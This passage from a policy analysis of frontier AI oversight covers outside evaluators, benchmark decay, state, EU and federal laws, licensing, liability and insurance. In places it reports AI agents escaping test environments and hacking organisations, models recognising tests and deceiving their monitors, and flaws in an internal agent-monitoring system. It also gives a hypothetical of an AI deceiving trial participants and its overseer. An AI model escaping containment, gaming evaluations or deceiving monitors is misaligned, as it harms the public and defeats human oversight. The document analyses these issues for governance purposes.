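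The November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it, so its redactions don't show how the new terms will work. Much will depend on how narrowly Anthropic defines what it may remove. Removing customer data and legal advice is easy to justify, but details of a model's architecture, which are also off limits, could sometimes matter for safety.

A company can limit an outside check without redacting anything, by changing what the checker examines. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This was one of the more interesting things to check, because Anthropic had just called on its industry to slow down. METR had not reached any conclusion about the split, and Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the decision.

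### When a test stops measuring

METR's central figure comes from benchmarks, which become less reliable with use. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco, 2026) argues that a test loses its meaning once people aim at it, an observation it traces to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. University researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads.

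An AI developer could cheat deliberately in the same way, but Gasser and colleagues are more concerned that it could happen unintentionally. Developers use test results to decide how to train a model, so training favours whatever scores well, and the model may learn to recognise tests without being taught to. A model can't train on questions its developer has never seen, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that nothing stands between the evaluation and the model's adaptation to it. But keeping questions out of the training data is difficult. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data.

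The usual remedy is to write a harder test. Gasser and colleagues accept this is necessary but also want overseers to check regularly whether a test still measures what it should. Warning signs include a sudden run of near-perfect scores, leading models all scoring about the same, and benchmark gains that do not show up in real use.

An evaluator could check whether a public safety test has become less informative by writing new questions of the same kind and keeping them private. Suppose a model answers 95% of the public test correctly but only 80% of 400 new questions. Chance would typically shift the 80% figure by about two percentage points, too little to explain the 15-point gap. If the new questions are no harder, part of the public score reflects familiarity with the test.

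Benchmarks that no longer measure progress well could make METR's estimate too high or too low. If Anthropic has increasingly trained its models on tasks like those in the index, real progress has been slower than the scores suggest. But many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, meaning that models already get almost everything right. A model that goes from 97% to 98% may have improved a great deal even though its index score barely changes. METR was right to use interviews and internal measures as well, which makes the redaction of those measures a more serious problem.

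Gasser and colleagues propose a "sunset clause" under which a benchmark becomes invalid unless somebody revalidates it. This would stop companies from citing passes on obsolete tests. However, if a company had to pass a test before releasing a model, and the test expired with no replacement, the company might face no test. It would be safer to stop counting a pass as evidence of safety but still require one, because a model that fails even an easy test should not be released.

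They also want overseers to use several measures that could contradict one another, and to monitor models after release. They cite a March 2026 study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it. Better monitoring would show whether the earlier tests had predicted anything. It would come too late for an irreversible failure, so it would mainly help improve the tests for later models.

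### Three checks with the same flaw

Suppose a developer's own testers, a nonprofit and a government institute each examine a model, and each misses one danger in 10. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss one danger in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that in one case out of 20, a shared flaw causes all three to miss the danger. They might all use the same benchmark, or rely on the same badly kept company record. Each may still miss only one danger in 10, but about 50 out of 1,000 dangers now get past all three, instead of one.

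Adding a fourth checker with the same flaw would help no more than adding a third monitor built from the same model. But a much worse checker, who missed half of all dangers for unrelated reasons, would cut the number of missed dangers to about 25. A regulator choosing an additional evaluator should therefore often prefer one with different methods and sources to one with a slightly better record.

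Gasser and colleagues use the Hubble Space Telescope as a warning. Its main mirror was the wrong shape by about two microns, a fraction of the width of a hair. The contractor had tested the mirror with a very precise instrument that was set up incorrectly. NASA's inquiry found that two cruder instruments had shown signs of the error before launch. The contractor had dismissed those results because it trusted the more precise instrument.

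AI evaluators are closely connected. METR is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, belongs to a consortium run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and advises the European AI Office. These ties spread scarce expertise, but they may also lead other evaluators to miss the same problems METR misses. Anthropic gave METR and SecureBio different parts of its August report to review, so they were not really checking each other. An evaluator that collects its own evidence, for example by interviewing staff privately or drawing its own sample of records, adds more protection than another reader of the same report.

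### Who should pay and choose the checker?

AI companies currently choose their evaluators. METR has still criticised Anthropic openly, and has acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. A less principled evaluator might not say such things publicly.

Job offers can influence evaluators as much as fees can. During the November assessment, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Disclosure was the right response, but few people have these skills, and AI companies can pay them far more than a nonprofit can. American law bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave government, from working for a bank they supervised. Evaluators with access to a developer's secrets could accept a similar rule, ideally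 with pay during the waiting period.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Economists tested a remedy for this dependence on fees. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Measuring pollution is also much easier than judging whether an AI model is deceptive.

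For AI, each large developer could pay into a common fund for auditors in proportion to its spending on computing. Auditors paid from the fund would lose no income by reporting bad news, whereas an auditor with three clients loses a third of its income if one of them leaves. Somebody other than the developer would then assign the auditors. Because an auditor may have worked for a competitor, the developer could be allowed to reject one name from a short list.

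An endowment would protect an evaluator from politicians as well as companies. The evaluator would need $500 million to spend $20 million a year at a 4% withdrawal rate. That is 0.025% of Anthropic's $2 trillion stock market value in November. But METR's main difficulty would remain, because even a rich evaluator would have to wait for a company to invite it. An evaluator that nobody could dismiss might also become complacent. A government could check for this by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the evaluator found.

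Anthropic has compared its new arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Both arrangements give outside reviewers desks and laptops inside the company. But a bank cannot refuse its examiners, and their agency can order it to change. METR cannot require Anthropic to admit it or order the company to change. After METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working systems. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified the fixes.

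Some legislators want to make audits compulsory. A smaller step would be to send each unredacted assessment to the company's board, any trust or foundation above it, and a government agency. The board would also have to answer every serious finding in writing within, say, 30 days, and the evaluator could then check whether the company had done what its board promised.

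## What does the law require before harm is done?

California already requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and follow them, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will require them to undergo an independent audit every year. These laws give officials and the public more information, but none lets a regulator stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally. The European Commission has stronger powers, but they work best on models already released.

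### Three state laws with a common core

New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a large frontier developer, so the three laws cover mostly the same companies. All three address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

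California's law, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires a company to explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights, how it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and how it manages the risks of internal use. By the day it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

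New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act follows California's law closely but creates a specialist office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules (New York State Senate, 2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and its contacts. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, except that the office cannot refuse a filing on safety grounds.

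An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Some releases would therefore have been unlawful before anyone was hurt. The original bill also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final text dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of those amounts.

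The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mainly adds a yearly audit. Auditors will see unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework. They do not have to decide whether that framework is strict enough. The state receives only a redacted copy of their report.

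| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Commission's enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 15 days | The same, but within 72 hours | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents |
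| What the regulator can stop | Nothing | Nothing on safety grounds | Nothing on safety grounds | It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| Whistleblowers | Specific protection for safety staff | None in the final act | Similar to California | General EU whistleblower directive |

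Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. That is probably right for published documents, since a company has little reason to write one framework for Illinois and another for Texas.

### What the state laws leave out

A developer must tell the state about a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same way. The definition leaves out some events that matter a great deal for irreversible failures. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or injury. If thieves copied a model and kept it for months before using it, these laws would not require the company to report the theft during that time.

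The law treats deception more strictly. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it even if nobody is harmed. The developer does not have to report deception that happens in a test designed to provoke it.

A narrow definition saves officials from sorting through thousands of trivial reports. But the theft of model weights is not trivial, and a state that learned of it within three days could at least start preparing.

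The fines are small for companies of this size. A model that brings in $20 billion a year earns $1 million about every 26 minutes. The laws have more force than the fines suggest, because directors of a Delaware company may not knowingly have it break the law to make money. A large developer also risks a penalty for making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can comply by promising less. After weakening a framework, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

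California protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They can report evidence of a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

A large developer must also let these employees report anonymously within the company, give them monthly updates and pass their reports to its directors every quarter. This helps stop managers from filtering out bad news, although a quarterly report may come too late if a release is days away. The Illinois General Assembly passed a bill with very similar provisions. Employees not covered by these provisions have to rely on general whistleblower law, even though an engineer working on something else may be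 the first to notice that a model has escaped.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever it is based, and places heavier duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) explains.

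*Article 91* and *Article 92* allow the European Commission to demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined, up to €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in turnover.

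These powers could prevent an irreversible failure if the Commission found the danger in time and the model still ran on the developer's computers. A recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, and it does little about a model that a company uses only internally, since there is no product to withdraw. The Commission also cannot request measures to reduce a systemic risk unless its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

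### Does the law apply to a test?

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations in the summer of 2026.

In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports. The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath. It is relying on its general power to sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can act without waiting for Congress. But because it is a consumer protection agency, it may find it easier to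 show that a company misled customers than that a training run was too dangerous.

The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it has only requested information and is assessing the replies, which arrived on 24 November.

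The companies may have a strong defence. The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, and MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the law needs updating. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the Act would apply if a model escaped from the test and affected the EU market.

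On that reading, if two companies ran the same careless test and only one company's agents escaped, only that company would have broken the law. The threat of a fine would still give both a reason to take care. But the Commission could not order either to improve the test before an escape, and an order after an irreversible escape would be useless.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would protect people better, because a company could be in breach before anything escaped, but it is harder to reconcile with an exemption for research. Parliament and the member states could resolve that conflict by amending the Act so that the exemption no longer covers tests in which an escape could do serious harm outside the company.

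### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would create national rules for frontier AI and add several provisions that the state laws lack.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce who would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer comply by promising very little. Large developers would need a yearly audit and would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. The list of reportable incidents includes theft of model weights and loss of control, and does not mention death or injury. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

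A developer would count as "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Each very large developer would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards were adequate. Safeguards would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

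That standard is too weak for irreversible failures. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to release a model, immediate release brought benefits of 20 against an expected loss of 15, so the model would pass, even though waiting for a perfect test was worth nearly twice as much as releasing it at once. A better standard would also depend on whether the company could learn something important by waiting.

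The bill's emergency orders are its most important tool for preventing a first irreversible failure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day per violation, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

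Someone has to notice the danger before the Secretary can issue an order. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, but only the very large developers would have to hire such an organisation. A model that concealed its abilities might never appear to pose an imminent risk. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a model on such grounds, so no other agency could act if the Secretary were unwilling.

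### Overriding the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own requirements for developers on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets, and gives no expiry date for the override.

Roll Call reported that the same sponsors released a broader draft in June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which included a three-year limit. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this draft, too, could override all three state laws.

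Obernolte's office argues that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of rules. This is a reasonable aim, since filing the same report in several formats does not improve safety. But the three state laws are already very similar, so the patchwork is fairly small. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, so if the override took effect immediately, developers might spend half a year with neither state duties nor detailed federal ones. Members of both parties oppose an override. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called a federal override a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

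LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no progress on the bill since the House sent it to committees the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan is now reworking the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could keep experimenting with stricter rules. It would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that build their successors with little human help.

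President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development and could veto such a bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so supporters would have to win over about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even overcoming a Senate filibuster would usually take four Republican votes. Some Republicans support rules for frontier AI, but a strict law before 2029 would need either the president's agreement or votes from many Republicans.

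### Licences and company-wide rules

Under a licensing law, a company would need a regulator's approval before going ahead. In May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a similar system to a US Senate committee, in which an agency would license AI work above a certain level of capability.

The harms a licence could prevent depend on when a company must obtain it. A licence required only for release would come too late to prevent theft of the weights or a failure during internal use. A licence required for training would come early enough, but the regulator would have no finished model to test. The regulator would have to judge the company's security, the behaviour of smaller models and the strength of the controls meant to contain the new one. Requiring a second approval before internal use would let the regulator test the finished model while the company could still keep it isolated.

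Alternatively, a law could cover everything a company does, as bank supervision does for banks. A regulator would examine the company's security, staff and decisions year-round. This would help with internal systems that change weekly and never have a launch date. It would also cover a powerful model that the company had distilled, using little computing power, from a larger one. The existing laws already do some of this by requiring a company's framework to cover internal use, but they apply only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model above the computing threshold.

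A company-wide rule still needs a way to decide which companies to cover. If it covered companies based on their spending, a small firm with an unusually efficient method could escape it. A supervisor that works with the same few companies for years may also come to adopt their point of view.

Compliance costs are another problem because they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a licence required $50 million worth of tests and staff, it would cost 0.1% of a year's revenue at a company earning $50 billion and 10% at one earning $500 million. Established companies might therefore welcome a strict licence that kept competitors out. If a small company's model were as dangerous as a large company's, it would be better for the state to pay for its tests than to exempt it.

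### A ban while the regulator learns

In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, the legal scholar Matthew Wansley proposed temporary bans because ordinary American rulemaking demands too much evidence too soon. An agency has to publish a proposed rule, respond to comments, show that the benefits justify the costs and defend the rule in court. Companies can submit large numbers of comments, knowing that a judge may strike down the rule if the agency fails to answer an important one. The agency often lacks the facts to answer comments about a new technology, so it delays regulating.

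Wansley would let an agency restrict a risky technology and organise experiments without first going through the ordinary rulemaking procedure, and would shield some of the agency's decisions from court review. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to either make a rule through that procedure or lift the restriction.

An AI regulator could use such experiments to compare methods of oversight. Suppose it planted 200 faults in the work of AI agents under each of two monitoring systems, and the first system caught 60% while the second caught 75%. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the regulator would have good grounds for requiring the second system, at least for faults of that kind.

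A regulator could not run an experiment to see whether a model would take over if given the chance. Wansley himself doubted that randomised experiments would be feasible or ethical for catastrophic risks. They would also be of little use for dangers that take decades to appear, because the ban would have to last so long that it would no longer be meaningfully temporary.

Several members of Congress want bans that do not depend on experiments. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause advanced AI development until the government sets up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until certain federal safeguards exist.

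Both bans would apply before harm, so they could prevent a first irreversible failure if companies obeyed and foreign developers did not take their place. But each ban would end when an institution or safeguard was in place, even if no one had learned how to make the technology safe. A new agency could open within a year and still know little more than Congress does now. It would be better to tie the end of a ban to particular evidence, such as tests showing that a monitoring system catches models trained to deceive it.

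Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have a way to shut down their AI systems before any harm occurs. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after the systems had caused certain catastrophic incidents.

### Who has to prove what?

| Approach | Who has to prove what | What happens if nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | The state must prove that the company broke a reporting duty or its own framework | The company continues |
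| EU powers; FRONTIER Act emergency orders | The regulator must justify its intervention | The company continues |
| Licence | The company must prove that the step is safe enough | The company waits |
| Supervision of the whole company | The company must show that it is well run; the supervisor must usually justify an order | Mostly, the company continues |
| Temporary ban with experiments | The regulator needs a plausible danger at first and full evidence for a permanent rule | The company waits until the ban expires |

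The burden of proof matters most when evidence is poor, as it often is for frontier AI. Suppose companies want to release 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. If the regulator must prove danger and can do so for three of the 10, the other seven are released along with all 190 safe models. Now suppose the companies must prove safety, and they succeed for 76 of the safe models and, by mistake, one dangerous one. Shifting the burden to the companies stops six more dangerous models and holds back 114 safe ones, or 19 for each additional dangerous model stopped.

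Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the dangerous models would do. Holding back 19 useful products to prevent one bad but repairable failure would usually not be justified. It is much easier to justify if the failure would be irreversible, and easier still if companies can eventually prove that most of the 114 are safe.

Wansley points out that a rule banning a new technology until someone proves it safe gives no clear answer when the technology also reduces an existing danger, as an AI system that finds software flaws does. A regulator could license such a system for defenders first, then require the developer to prove much more before publishing the weights, because publication can't be undone.

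### How the laws can change

A law that only a legislature can change will soon be out of date. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but only to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Legislators would still have to pass any change, and the department has no duty to review the law's narrow definition of an incident. In Illinois, the first official report with recommended updates is not due until January 2029. If companies produce a new generation of models every six months, they will have trained about four more generations by then.

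New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could probably require companies to report stolen weights without waiting for the legislature to amend the law. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them, according to the sponsors' summary. Raising them would keep ordinary companies out of the rules as computing became cheaper, but the Under Secretary could not extend the rules to dangerous models that needed less computing.

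Giving officials this freedom lets a new administration weaken the rules as quickly as its predecessor strengthened them. Legislators could reduce this risk by setting minimum requirements in the law, letting officials add to them and, as with companies' own rules, requiring new evidence before anyone relaxes the additions.

California and New York gave their laws no expiry date. That is sensible for duties that protect the public, because a deadlocked legislature could otherwise let them lapse just as models became more dangerous. Expiry dates are more useful for emergency powers and bans, because officials must then justify each extension, and they would also suit a federal override of state law. The three-year limit in the June draft would have made Congress decide again by about 2030, whereas the override in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would last until Congress repealed it.

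## Can liability and insurance work when the loss exceeds any payment?

Legislators need to know something about a danger before they can write a rule against it. Under liability, they instead make companies pay for the harm they cause and leave the companies to work out how to prevent it. A company that has to pay should keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost more than it saves in expected damages. For example, a $1 million safeguard that removes a 1% chance of paying $500 million saves $5 million on average, so it is worth buying even if no official knows about it.

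Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent damage that exceeds what it could pay. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss is an expected harm of $1 billion. But a company worth $50 billion can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million, or 5% of the harm. On average, it would save money by refusing a $60 million safeguard that removed the danger completely. If the failure killed everyone, no one could sue. Executives would still want to prevent their own deaths, but they would want that without any law.

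Even the largest companies might be unable to pay for a trillion-dollar disaster. Anthropic's stock market value is about $2 trillion, but much of that consists of profits that investors expect in the future, and a company that had just caused such a disaster could not count on many of them.

### How much safety is worth buying?

The Yale legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three sets of safeguards. The last two columns show the cost of the safeguards plus the damages the developer should expect to pay.

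| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total if it pays for all the harm | Total if it can lose only $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The developer would choose the comprehensive safeguards if it had to pay for all the harm. Because it can lose only $5 billion, it chooses the basic ones, which makes a disaster ten times as likely.

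The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. American law applies this to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* In most other cases, the injured person has to prove that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care.

Weil wants strict liability for frontier AI, while Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it lets a careful company escape liability. If a court would accept the advanced safeguards as reasonable care, the developer could pay $50 million for them and expect to owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic ones. Ramakrishnan thinks this rule would also encourage the comprehensive safeguards, but on his own figures the incentive would be too weak, because they cost $200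 million and a developer that took no precautions would expect to lose only $100 million.

### Charging for a disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that no court could collect damages after the worst catastrophes. Weil proposes collecting them earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could easily have been much worse. The court would award punitive damages on top of compensation, in proportion to the uninsurable risk the company had taken.

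In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and deceives the system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 people, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each injured participant therefore receives $20 million in addition to the $100,000.

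That amount is right only if a risky deployment is almost certain to lead to a lawsuit. Suppose only one in ten equally dangerous deployments injures someone who can sue. A company would then expect to pay $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm, so the court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference. If the chance of a lawsuit were below 4%, the correct award would be more than a $50 billion company is worth, and the company would again be unable to pay in full.

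Weil acknowledges that his scheme works badly if companies expect few of these smaller incidents. In the discussion below his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the incidents that get them sued without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore base the award partly on whether the same precautions would have reduced the risk of both.

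A figure like 0.2% is also very hard to prove. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to improve defences. If a court thought the test had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, Weil's method would add the same amount in punitive damages. If the court put the chance at 1 in 100, it would add $10 billion. Honest experts could probably disagree by a factor of 100, and neither companies nor insurers could plan around such a wide range.

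Weil replies that regulators must also estimate the risk, and must do so before anything has gone wrong. A jury would know how the system had failed and would hear experts from both sides. This is a fair answer to those who would rather leave the decision to regulators, but Ramakrishnan points out that injured people may struggle to find experts willing to testify for them, because many outside specialists used to work for the companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

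American law would also have to change. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no case in which a court based the amount on harm that never happened. A legislature could change those rules, but it could not remove the constitutional limit on excessive awards. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and Weil's example requires an award 200 times the compensation.

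### What a company may prefer not to know

A company that studies a danger creates documents that could later show it knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan worries that liability therefore discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society relies on them to find most of those risks.

Liability may even give a developer a reason to publish a model's weights. If a criminal attacks a hospital using a model running on the developer's computers, the developer's records may show which model it was, but if the criminal has downloaded the weights, the victims may never be able to prove whose model harmed them. A negligence rule weakens this incentive, because a court might decide that publishing the weights was careless.

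A company can also become more reckless after its first disaster. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to owe $60 billion in damages. Its shareholders will get nothing if it is careful, but they might keep something if a dangerous new model earns $20 billion before the court decides the case.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on companies that harm someone after failing to look for the danger or to hire independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough and concludes that developers also need legal duties that apply before harm occurs. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had already given lawsuits a supporting role until proper regulation arrives, whereas Weil wants liability at the centre, with regulation filling the gaps. Ramakrishnan has the better case on irreversible failures, because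 Weil's punitive damages depend on a smaller failure happening first.

### How nuclear operators insure themselves

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more capable. A company could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it, or investors to provide enough money to self-insure. He has suggested a similar requirement for training. These requirements would give a more cautious decision-maker a say before any harm occurred.

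The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 already requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each site buys $500 million of private cover for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this adds about $15 billion. A possible 5% surcharge brings the total to just over $16 billion. If damages exceeded that, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

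The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about other operators' safety. A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. This probably strengthens the peer pressure that INPO, the industry's own inspection body, relies on.

The largest test so far was Three Mile Island, where the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses and paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

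According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), nuclear insurers put considerable effort into pricing the risk at each site. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, or 0.2% of the $500 million cover. But the insurer would lose the same $500 million whether an accident cost $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has a strong reason to prevent accidents but little reason to spend more on preventing the worst ones.

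Weil rejects this model for AI because the cap leaves the public with the largest losses. He thinks that is tolerable for reactors, since regulators know how to make them safe, but nobody yet knows how to make AI systems of any capability safe. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes an industry report that outlines an AI version with roughly $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. A $30 billion pool would pay for 3% of a $1 trillion loss. Still, if six developers contributed equally, each would have $5 billion at risk from the others' mistakes and so a good reason to want them inspected.

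### Insurers as inspectors

Insurers have improved safety before. In 1896 American fire insurers founded the association that still writes many of the country's fire codes. In 1959 car insurers paid to set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and manufacturers have long designed cars with its crash tests in mind. The Institute for Law & AI explains why an insurer might invest in safety when its customers would not. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door. Its owner has little financial reason to consider that benefit, but an insurer covering the whole street saves money on every house.

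One specialist firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already requires customers to meet a safety standard for AI agents, with outside tests every quarter. But comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out that this kind of inspection depends on liability. A company that would never have to pay for a harm has no need to insure against it.

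The record of insurance against cyberattacks is less encouraging. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) uses it to argue that insurers may not make AI much safer. According to CSIS's summary of their research, cyber insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, and often reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped to finance the criminals.

### What insurers cover in 2026

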